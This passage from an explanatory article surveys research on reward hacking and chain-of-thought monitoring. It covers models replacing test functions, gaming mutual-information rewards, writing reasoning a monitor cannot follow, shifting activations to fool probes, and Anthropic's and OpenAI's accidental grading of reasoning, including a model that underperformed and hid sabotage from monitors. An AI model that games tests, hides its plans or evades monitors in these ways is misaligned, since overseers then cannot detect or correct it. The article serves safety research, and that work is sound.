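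The effect was weaker on Lean. In the penalized Python and mathematics runs, the mutual-information estimate and the monitor's accuracy had fallen together, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87, so keeping one high could be expected to keep the other high. On Lean the correlation was about −0.1, which the researchers think probably explains the weaker result. But when they repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, hacking fell from 98% with the monitor alone to 18% with the new reward.

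A comparison experiment rewarded the model whenever the monitor's verdict was right, which held hacking to about 6% on Lean. But this method requires knowing which attempts were hacks, and a developer who knows that could fix the task reward directly.

The new reward also needs careful tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Python task, a low cap left too much hacking, while a high cap led the model to write very simple reasoning and outputs that often weren't even working hacks. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 needed a multiplier of 100 instead of 20 because its estimates were almost a hundred times smaller.

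### Gaming the mutual-information reward

A model can make its output predictable by copying it into its reasoning. On Lean, the full output appeared in the reasoning 53% of the time, compared with never in the models trained on the true measure. When the researchers deleted all copied passages and reran the monitor, its accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on every task. Much of the Lean copying seems to have been drafting. The model typically started writing a candidate translation a little over halfway through its reasoning, and it sometimes corrected the candidate before submitting.

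These small models may never have discovered that they could game the reward. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, for 500 steps on difficult science questions. In one version of the prompt, they told it nothing about the new reward. In another, they told it that the evaluator favors reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In a third, they explained the estimator and how to exploit it.

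| Prompt | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Explicit gaming | Mutual-information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the reward | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.051 |
| Told that predictable answers score well | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.064 |
| Told how the estimator works | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.058 |

The researchers used a separate language model to judge whether the model was gaming the reward on purpose. In one case the model plainly was, and its reasoning included the observation that repeating the answer would produce high mutual information. But such cases were rare, and the researchers don't consider the differences in the estimates meaningful.

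The form of the estimator helps explain this. If several attempts reach the same answer and all copy it into their reasoning, each answer is equally predictable from the other attempts' reasoning, so the copying earns no reward. To exploit the reward, a model would need to vary its answers across attempts and make each predictable only from its own reasoning, a strategy that is harder to find by chance.

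The test leaves a gap, however, because the prompts gave the model a reason to inflate the estimate but no reason to hide anything from a monitor. Copying also rose from 4% to 55% once the model had a hint about the reward, even though the change gained it little.

### Reasoning that only the model can use

Because the estimator uses the trained model's own probabilities, reasoning that the model can use but the monitor can't understand earns the full reward. To test this weakness, Anwar and colleagues built an adversarial task from simple equations, such as 59p + 2 = 3896. The model earned reward for giving the right answer while convincing the monitor that its reasoning would lead to a wrong one.

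Without the mutual-information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to leave out the arithmetic. For the equation above, it described 59 groups of items plus two extra, did no calculation, and correctly answered 66. The monitor rejected nearly all such reasoning. But the model needed some of the missing steps, so its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

With the new reward added, five runs went three different ways:

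- In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its steps.
- In three, it left out fewer steps but sometimes wrote mistakes that it then ignored. In a later sample from one of these runs, it wrote a square root where the problem called for division, and still gave the right answer.
- In the last, where the researchers had told the monitor to tolerate missing steps, the model wrote in Korean about the cost of traveling between cities. This run had the highest mutual-information estimate of all, but the model got most of its answers wrong.

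The second and third outcomes are closer to rewording than to omission, since the text still contains something the model uses. They also show that a high estimate doesn't guarantee that a person can check the reasoning. Models of this size were poor at such codes, but more capable models might not be. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, calculating the probabilities with the monitor model instead, because a monitor can't predict an output from a code it doesn't understand.

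A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), deals with private codes differently. It applies the mutual-information reward without a monitor, in a separate stage after ordinary training. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving old words new secret meanings.

The test used a Python model that had already learned to evade a monitor. It hacked 86% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. After the extra training with the constraint, hacking fell to 27%, correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining hacks. Without the constraint, hacking fell further, to 11%, but only 21% of solutions were correct. Most attempts there must have failed even the visible tests, so much of the apparent drop in hacking came from code that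 didn't work. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20% of attempts that weren't hacks, compared with 4% under the constraint.

Even without codes, *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, the reward can also encourage information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for. In the mathematics of Anwar and colleagues' own paper, the information that reasoning carries about an output is the sum of what it reveals about whether the output is a hack and what it reveals about everything else. The reward counts both equally. A model can therefore increase its reward by describing its variable names and the layout of its code, which makes its output more predictable, while leaving out that the answers are hardcoded.

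Some of the hacks that remained after the remedy fit this description. One Python problem required finding whole numbers x and y that satisfy ax + by = n. In one attempt, the model mentioned the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method, then wrote that it would hardcode the answers for simplicity, and the monitor caught it. In another attempt, the model mentioned the algorithm, discussed two general cases and submitted the same hardcoded answers, and the monitor approved.

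## Penalties on the code a model submits

A monitor that reads a model's submitted code should be harder to evade than one that reads its reasoning, because a model can cheat without writing out its plan, but the cheat has to be in the code to earn a reward. The main test of this idea is the run_tests() environment described earlier. Wong, Engels and Nanda released it in December 2025 with a comparison of remedies, *Steering RL Training*, and published a larger rerun in November 2026. The first results suggested that a small model will usually give up a penalized cheat, but in the rerun this held only under favorable conditions.

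Both studies used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with its written reasoning switched off. The results therefore cover what the model did and how it presented its code, not its written reasoning.

### A test function that the model can replace

The 992 training problems are medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode, and the untrained model solves about 20% of them. The prompt mentions run_tests() but doesn't say that the model can replace it. The model tried to replace it in 0.09% of its submissions before training.

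With no intervention, the models in every run found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, they hacked 79% of the time on test problems, and another 14% of the time they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. Some replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some contained wrong tests that matched the model's wrong answers. A monitor that recognized only one of these types would have left the others available as substitutes.

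The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones.

### Penalty and screening compared

The researchers tried each monitor both with screening and with a penalty of 3.0 points, equal to the reward for passing. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with screening |
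|---|---|---|---|
| The real tests | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| The real tests, with some verdicts flipped at random | 90% | 15% on average, from one failed run | Less protection than the penalty |
| Probe of internal activations | 80% | 0% | One of three runs failed |
| Language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | About 50% | Still reduced | Two of three runs failed |

With perfect detection, the models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. This is good evidence that they abandoned the loophole, because their code passed the real tests. However, the environment has only one known loophole and the perfect monitor covers every version of it, so the only other known way to earn the 3.0 points was to solve the problem. The result shows that a penalty doesn't lead to substitution when a model has almost no substitutes available, but Yudkowsky's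 argument is about domains with more options than anyone can list.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The researchers trained theirs on examples of hacks from the same environment. With the probe penalty, no run produced more than three hacks during all of training. The probe did better than the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, perhaps because it also reacted to early signs of hacking. But chance may explain some of the difference. The simulated monitor's 15% average hack rate came from a single run that must have hacked about 45% of the time, and no penalty run hacked that often under a simulated monitor with only 70% accuracy.

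The language model's row shows why accuracy is a poor summary of a monitor. Accuracy is the share of all submissions that the monitor labels correctly. This judge's recall, the share of hacks it caught, was about 85–95%, so its low accuracy came mostly from flagging innocent code. Because of those false flags, the model being trained missed out on much of the coding skill it would otherwise have gained.

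By the threshold condition, the judge's penalty shouldn't have been enough to prevent hacking. If the judge caught 90% of hacks and flagged half of honest submissions, a hack would average 0.8 points, while an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success would average −0.4. Hacking may have stayed rare because it was so rare at the start that training had few unflagged hacks to reinforce. If so, the protection depended partly on luck, and hacking would have had more chances to take hold in a longer run.

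Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But screening harmed coding skill less than the penalty did, with an advantage of 2.3 percentage points at equal monitor accuracy.

### Why screening left the habit in place

Even when screening removed every hack, replacement test functions became more common, and completed hacks then gradually increased. In the rerun, Wong and colleagues found that perfect screening failed in four of ten runs.

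The cause is that a submission that replaces run_tests() counts as a hack only if it fails the real tests. The monitor therefore doesn't flag a submission that replaces the function but also solves the problem. That submission earns the full reward, and GRPO reinforces all of it, including the replacement function. When the model does the same on a harder problem and its solution is wrong, the submission is a hack. Screening discards the hack but doesn't make it less likely. Training with a penalty makes the model less likely to replace the function, because a penalized hack scores below any correct solution to the same problem.

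These correct submissions are the unflagged option most like hacking, but they are not plan substitution as defined earlier, which requires the new plan to serve the old aim. Here the replacement function gains nothing, because the solution would have passed anyway. The monitor is better described as prohibiting a result but not the conduct, and the model kept replacing run_tests() on problems where doing so was harmless. A monitor that flagged every replacement would have caught this. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they taught their monitor to recognize failed attempts at cheating.

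### A penalty that was too small

The one penalty run that failed used a monitor that was right 90% of the time. According to the averages given earlier, honest work should have earned 1.25 points under such a monitor, and hacking only 0.8.

Those averages mix easy and hard problems, whereas GRPO compares submissions on the same problem. When the model almost never solves a problem, the alternative to a hack is a wrong answer, which earns 0.5 for compiling. A hack that averages 0.8 then earns more, even though the monitor catches nine in ten hacks. In the failed run, the monitor missed a few hacks at around step 50, which raised the average reward for hacking. By step 100, about 20% of submissions were hacks, although the monitor's accuracy had stayed high throughout.

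The researchers suggest a penalty of 4.0, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1. The threshold condition gives a similar figure. On a problem the model never solves, a hack earns 3.0 more reward than honest work, and the monitor flags hacks 80 percentage points more often, so the penalty must exceed 3.0/0.8, or 3.75. A larger penalty also takes more reward from honest work that the monitor wrongly flags, so it tends to harm coding skill.

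Easier problems act on the other side of the inequality by raising the expected reward for honest work. In the rerun, all the unmonitored runs hacked on the standard problems, but only 60% hacked on an easier set, of which the untrained model already solved 49%. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the hacking.

### The larger rerun

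The researchers stressed that three runs per setup are few. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop version of the work, reported that the best interventions matched loophole-free training without significantly more hacking. The November 2026 paper, however, used ten runs per setup and 400 steps instead of 200, and the model hacked in most runs under ordinary probe and judge penalties.

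Part of the explanation is how the ordinary probe was trained. A developer who doesn't yet know what hack a model will find has no examples of it, so Wong and colleagues trained this probe on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy. Tested on sample hacks before the model's training began, it caught 51% and wrongly flagged about 10% of other submissions. With a penalty of 3.0, the average hack would still earn about 2.0 points, compared with about 0.8 for an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success, so the penalty was too small even before the model had learned to evade detection.

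But the models also learned to evade the monitors. Models trained against the probe first favored hacks that it already scored as harmless. Once hacking was common, their activations shifted so that the probe gave the same kind of text a lower score. Models trained against the judge more often added material that made their hacks look legitimate. The models kept replacing the test function and changed mainly how the replacement looked to the monitor, which is closer to rewording than to plan substitution. In the December runs that hacked, monitor accuracy had fallen by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, which hinted at evasion, but the researchers had too few runs to establish the link.

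Adding a second judge may not help much. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%, that of three other judges fell by 30–34%, although none of those three had affected the reward. Stronger judges held up better when Wong and colleagues used them in training, even though all the judges had scored similarly beforehand. Random errors did less damage than the errors of real monitors. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat real ones of equal or higher measured accuracy.

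Wong and colleagues also tried a probe trained on hacks from the first three unmonitored runs, and it again suppressed hacking. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the activations didn't shift. But in seven runs with the data in a different order, the activations shifted about as much as they had under the ordinary probe. So training had weakened the monitor even where the model behaved well.

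In one run with a very sensitive version of the ordinary probe, the model never took up hacking, yet the probe initially flagged around 60% of its submissions. These flags were all false alarms, and they had almost disappeared by the end of the run because training changed the activations. On a separate set of real hacks, the probe's recall dropped from 89% to 48%. The drop in flags did not mean that the model had abandoned hacking or was hiding a plan, but training left the developer with a monitor that would miss about half of any later hacks.

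When used with probes, screening avoided this problem, since a flagged submission contributes nothing to the update and changing the score gains little. Screening didn't stop the models from using hacks that the probe already missed.

Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, up to a point. In the most extreme setup, the penalty rose with the probe's score to a maximum of 6.0, twice the reward for passing. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up submitting only incorrect code, such as a function that returned its input unchanged, similar to the empty file in the earlier example.

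The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. On medical questions, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and on short biographies it gave too much weight to the number of facts, true or not. They used more sensitive monitors, easier problems and either a stronger judge or a screening probe. On the medical task, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. On the biographies, the improved judge reduced invented detail by 86 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

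Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. Their results come from a single small model, Qwen3-4B, which is probably a fairly easy test for a remedy. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless asked to look for hacks, and that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily.

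### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

A penalty gives a model an incentive to evade the monitor. *Inoculation prompting* removes this incentive by requesting or permitting the bad behavior in the training prompt. The developer deletes the request or permission before releasing the model, hoping the model has learned to behave this way only when the prompt allows it.

The best-known use comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on its own production training environments. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack coding tasks there also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies Anthropic tried, a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable most reliably stopped the spread from hacking to these other behaviors, though the models still hacked. *Steering RL Training* adds that penalties based on perfect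 detection also limited the spread.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the prompt's effect with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about possible hacks. Models that learned to hack ended up doing so nearly all the time. Without permission to hack, these models became more misaligned on unrelated tests, but with it, their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny report that a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

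The open benchmark instead tested whether the hacking itself stops once the permission is gone. The loophole stayed open in the final test, and results varied widely, with some runs hacking rarely and others almost always. The most protective prompt set passing the tests as the model's only objective and then described the loophole. It also reduced coding skill the most.

Two other studies have similarly conflicting results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with an editable test file. The hacking rate was close to 100% under the training prompt and fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the instruction about the loophole. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports only partial and inconsistent suppression, with average hacking rates from 23% to 45% depending on the test prompt. Describing the exact loophole may help, and the most protective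 benchmark prompt did so, but developers who know a loophole well enough to describe it can usually close it.

Anthropic nevertheless relies on inoculation prompting to some extent. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists the method among its measures for its highest-risk training settings. In September 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues wrote in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that hacking is very hard to eliminate in large training runs. They recommend testing environments for loopholes, monitoring transcripts, and using inoculation prompting to limit the consequences of the hacks that remain.

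The prompt ties the behavior to a condition, which something else may later satisfy. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples under inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard questions, but prompts similar in form to the training prompt brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the effect may differ in reinforcement learning.

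Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English permission with a newly trained token that users cannot type, and removed that token before deployment. On a reward-hacking dataset, a Qwen model trained this way gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time when a user typed the English permission, compared with 14.7% for one trained with the English prompt. Their analysis indicates that the behavior remains in the model, tied to an input that users can't produce with ordinary text.

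## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately made a monitor part of the reward. Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward when they train their own models, but in 2026 both companies disclosed that they had sometimes failed. These errors may have put pressure on the reasoning of several of their most capable models. Neither company's disclosure shows that a model changed, reworded or omitted a plan in response.

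### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, made the case for this policy in a 2025 statement. They note that models have to write down their steps on some hard tasks, and often do so on other tasks too. On those other tasks, writing down the steps is only a habit that training can change.

A developer might score a model's reasoning for being short, valid, in a certain style or free of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this may make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

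The developer would be damaging a useful tool. While training its most advanced model at the time, OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking on coding tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it had only the agent's actions and outputs.

Korbak and colleagues don't propose an absolute ban on supervising a model's reasoning, because they think supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If it improved a model's alignment dramatically and reduced monitorability only slightly, they write, developers could decide that the tradeoff was worthwhile. They mainly ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls. They also decline to recommend showing the reasoning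 to users, since embarrassing passages would tempt companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

### Anthropic's errors

In December, Anthropic (2025) amended the documentation for its Claude Opus 4.5 model to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had made the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

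The same month, Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that it didn't train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, disclosed a second error that contradicts this. In about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computes the reward had access to the reasoning. The error also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the model the February report had assessed. The April document repeats the February statement with the word "generally" added.

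The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them.

A grader's access to the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning changed the score. A program that compares a final number with the correct one returns the same score whatever the reasoning contains, but a preference model that processes the reasoning along with the answer may well give higher scores to reasoning that looks careful or polite. Anthropic writes that the error would have applied "some supervision" to the reasoning, without specifying what the graders rewarded.

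The smaller incident may have been closer to a penalty on forbidden content. A grader of reports on misuse-related topics probably checks for harmful material, so the model could have scored higher by keeping it out of its reasoning as well as its report. Anthropic doesn't describe the grader, so this is an inference from the type of task.

Some pressure may also have come from older models. Anthropic acknowledges that its training of earlier models could in principle have directly penalized some unwanted content in the reasoning. It didn't use those methods for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. But each new model begins by imitating reasoning that its predecessors wrote, so a habit of leaving such content out could pass from one model to the next. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran some of the older models' transcripts through filters that had access to the reasoning, which resembles screening.

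### Signs of a change in Claude's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contained hidden codes. It fine-tuned two copies of the underlying base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and one with paraphrases, which should erase any message carried by word choice or punctuation. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original reasoning probably contained no useful code. The test doesn't rule out that the model described a plan in innocent-sounding words or left it out, because a paraphrase would keep the innocent-sounding description and couldn't restore the missing plan.

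In SHADE-Arena, a test more relevant to omission, a model must complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with only 26% for Opus 4.6. As a result, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected more often than earlier models, though still in only 18% of attempts.

A penalty on reasoning could produce this change, but so could many other differences between the two models. Before it reported the larger error, Anthropic suggested two other causes: that the models learned from their predecessors' reasoning, and that they sometimes write their thoughts in the reply, where training does act on them. The test also instructs the model to be stealthy, so it measures what the model can leave out when told to.

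Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. To find out, it would have to train a version without the error and compare the two.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that Anthropic should have found the error much sooner. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) adds an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning.

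Redwood estimates that finding the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours. Someone could have looked at 100 random samples of the exact text that the reward code received. If 8% of all samples were faulty, the chance that none of those 100 would be is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. For large-scale use, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes.

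Redwood also points out that Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, which may be why protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. Anthropic wrote that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflect a standard of rigor that would be inadequate for more capable models.

### OpenAI's evidence that monitoring still worked

Redwood's critique of Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of its rewards. OpenAI later reported that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect graded reasoning automatically, applied it to past training runs, and found the problem in several GPT-5 series models.

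OpenAI showed an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and the scores contributed to the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of attempts. The review focuses on how much the reasoning could have influenced the scores and whether that was enough to change the models. It doesn't describe what the graders rewarded or penalized.

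OpenAI's main evidence is a comparison between the scores of graders that could read the reasoning and those of graders that couldn't. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to the reasoning but had slightly different prompts, so the reasoning had no large effect on the scores.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the tests behind the score, 13 evaluations in 24 environments that measure how well a monitor can work out particular facts about a model's behavior from its reasoning. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably without the graded reasoning, and saw no effect on the score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

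In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning, for example to make it sound more confident. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties OpenAI was examining. In all but one of the experiments, OpenAI graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

In the personal judgment of Redwood Research's reviewer, OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra concern that deploying the affected models would otherwise have raised. The reviewer also estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

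Part of the remaining doubt concerns information that OpenAI didn't share. The reviewer wrote that the evidence is "absolutely not convincing" if readers assume that OpenAI reported only what supported its conclusion. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but kept the scale of its reinforcement learning a commercial secret.

### A rare penalty on admitting a goal

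Redwood describes a hypothetical case that would fit all of OpenAI's published evidence. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores. The grader gives those attempts a lower score and treats all others normally. The share of all training attempts that receive this penalty is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

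or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The larger number would be correct if the reasoning changed the grader's verdict on 1% of the attempts it scored, a rate that the review uses in a separate calculation.

Such a rare penalty could still have an effect because it always pushes in the same direction. An attempt that mentions the goal scores lower than an otherwise identical attempt that doesn't, and nothing else in this scenario rewards mentioning it. Over many attempts, the model could learn omission, leaving the goal out of its reasoning while still having it. This would hide a general aim, but the model might still describe its plans for particular tasks.

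Whether training would contain enough of these penalties depends on its scale. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. With the corrected share, about 150 million of those tokens would belong to penalized attempts. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, there would be about 15,000 penalties. By comparison, each 200-step run by Wong and colleagues contained about 51,000 attempts, and by halfway through, their models had discovered how to replace the test function.

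Redwood argues that even the tiny affected fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the total training in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning degrades. For this scenario, the correction weakens that comparison tenfold. The question remains open because the size of the run is a guess and nobody outside the company knows how many penalties it takes to suppress a rare statement in a model this capable.

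Redwood finds OpenAI's own experiments convincing only for the properties they tested. A model may stop making one unusual kind of remark much sooner than it becomes more confident throughout its reasoning, so Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals.

### Why the monitorability score could miss it

The monitorability score summarizes many kinds of behavior. A simplified version would be the percentage of 10,000 test transcripts in which a monitor reaches the right conclusion. If that score were 80%, chance alone would make it uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. If the model used to reveal a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the transcripts and then stopped, the score would fall by at most 0.1 points, which is too small a change to notice.

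The real score might fall even less. The tests behind it cover particular behaviors in particular environments. If no test prompts the model to mention the goal, the model can stop mentioning it and get the same score.

The comparison between graders has a similar weakness. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different prompts might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, even when neither can read the reasoning. An extra 0.1% of disagreement would be too small to distinguish from that variation. Redwood suggests a more sensitive measure, which averages the difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, using several prompts for each, and divides it by the normal spread of rewards during training.

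A search for the statements themselves would be more direct. If 0.1% of attempts early in training mentioned such a goal, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one mention. OpenAI staff, or the models they use to look for anomalies, may well have read enough transcripts to rule out this exact case. The staff told Redwood that they considered it unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They might still have missed a milder statement that was only loosely related to seeking power.

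Redwood thinks monitoring would still be of some use in this scenario. If the model tried to do something damaging, its reasoning would probably still reveal the attempt, because the penalty had affected only its statements about its goals. The main loss would be early evidence that the model was misaligned. Later models could also pick up the problem if OpenAI trained them on this model's outputs.

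### Pressure without a grader

A developer can put pressure on a model's reasoning without grading it directly. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence how they judge the answer, and a preference model will then learn from those judgments. Fixing loopholes that a developer found by reading the reasoning can also have this effect, because the loopholes that survive from one training run to the next will tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning them.

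Redwood Research suspects that such indirect pressure matters more than the accidents. In its critique of Anthropic, it guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It attributes most of the difference to Claude's tendency to treat its reasoning and its replies as much the same kind of text, so training on the replies also affects the reasoning. The review of OpenAI's findings likewise warns developers against focusing so much on accidental grading that they neglect these other causes.

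OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages from the card that distinguish tests that give the model an incentive to evade the monitor from tests that don't try to influence its behavior.

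When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage from the company's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden codes and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where leaving things out of the reasoning should be easiest.

OpenAI's summary of these findings doesn't identify a cause. If its detection system has kept graders from seeing Astra's reasoning, the decline must come from something else, such as indirect pressure, habits inherited from earlier models or greater general ability. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but it now also wants auditing methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

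## Avoiding payroll tax and accounting rules by their letter

In most AI experiments so far, models kept cheating in the same way but changed or dropped the words that a monitor flagged. Tax and company law have a longer record of people changing what they do instead. For example, when a new regulation covered one way of paying bonuses, British banks bought a different asset and paid bonuses with that.

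Doreen McBarnet, who studies how people use the law in practice, calls this *creative compliance*, meaning satisfying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Her evidence comes from in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, including some done for a study of company accounting with Christopher Whelan.

In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) describes four ways to respond to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), and others complain but pay (capitulative compliance). Some break the law, for instance by carrying undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase (non-compliance). People who can afford it may have lawyers repackage their affairs so that they can claim the tax doesn't apply (creative compliance).

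Creative compliance is plan substitution, while hiding cash is closer to omission. Willing and unwilling payment both look like abandonment, and a tax office that sees only the payments can't distinguish them. The difference may show only when an adviser offers a new scheme, since the unwilling payer has more reason to buy it.

According to McBarnet, people look for three things in a law: gaps, exemptions and precise rules. Her example of a gap concerns a British plan to charge value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, on heating fuel. Some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company, though the boilers stayed in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business and sold the institution hot water, which carried no VAT. People use an exemption by restructuring what they do to qualify for it, and they use a precise rule to see exactly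 where it stops applying. McBarnet argues that creative compliance works particularly well when rules are precise, although regulators often worry about vague wording.

### Bonuses in gold, wine and platinum

National insurance is a British payroll charge on employers and employees. Until 1985, employers paid it only on earnings up to a limit. *PAYE avoidance*, part of a manual from the UK tax authority, HMRC, explains that employers began looking for ways around the charge once the government removed that limit. Payments in kind were exempt, so employers paid bonuses in things that staff could quickly sell.

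In McBarnet's short account of what followed, financial firms paid bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognized exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which had a clear price and sold easily but wasn't traded on such an exchange. A minister's list in Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, shows that the government had to act more often than McBarnet's account describes. The table shows this list alongside what some employers turned to next, according to court judgments, press reports and later government statements.

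| Year | What the charge newly covered | What some employers used next |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Shares in other companies, government bonds, insurance policies | Gold bullion |
| 1993 | Commodities that could be sold on a recognized exchange or the London bullion market | Diamonds, fine wine, platinum sponge |
| 1994 | Gemstones, and alcohol on which nobody had paid UK duty | Antiques |
| 1995 | Any asset with "trading arrangements" | Shares in the employer's own company |
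| 1996 | Shares in the employer's own company | More complex schemes |

*Lilley corks up chateau-bottled bonuses* (Macintyre, 1994) describes a typical wine bonus, in which the bottles stayed in a place such as Switzerland, where they incurred no British duty or VAT. The employee received a contract of sale, and the proceeds went into their bank account. The employer saved its 10.2% contribution, or £10,200 on a bonus of £100,000. A minister pointed out in Hansard (1994) that the employee still owed income tax on the wine but could pay it later.

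Bankers disagreed about whether the 1994 ban on wine and gems would end the practice. One told Cope and Chote, in *Bankers resigned to bonuses crackdown*, that it was pointless to develop another scheme only for the government to stop it. Others assumed that accountants were already working on one.

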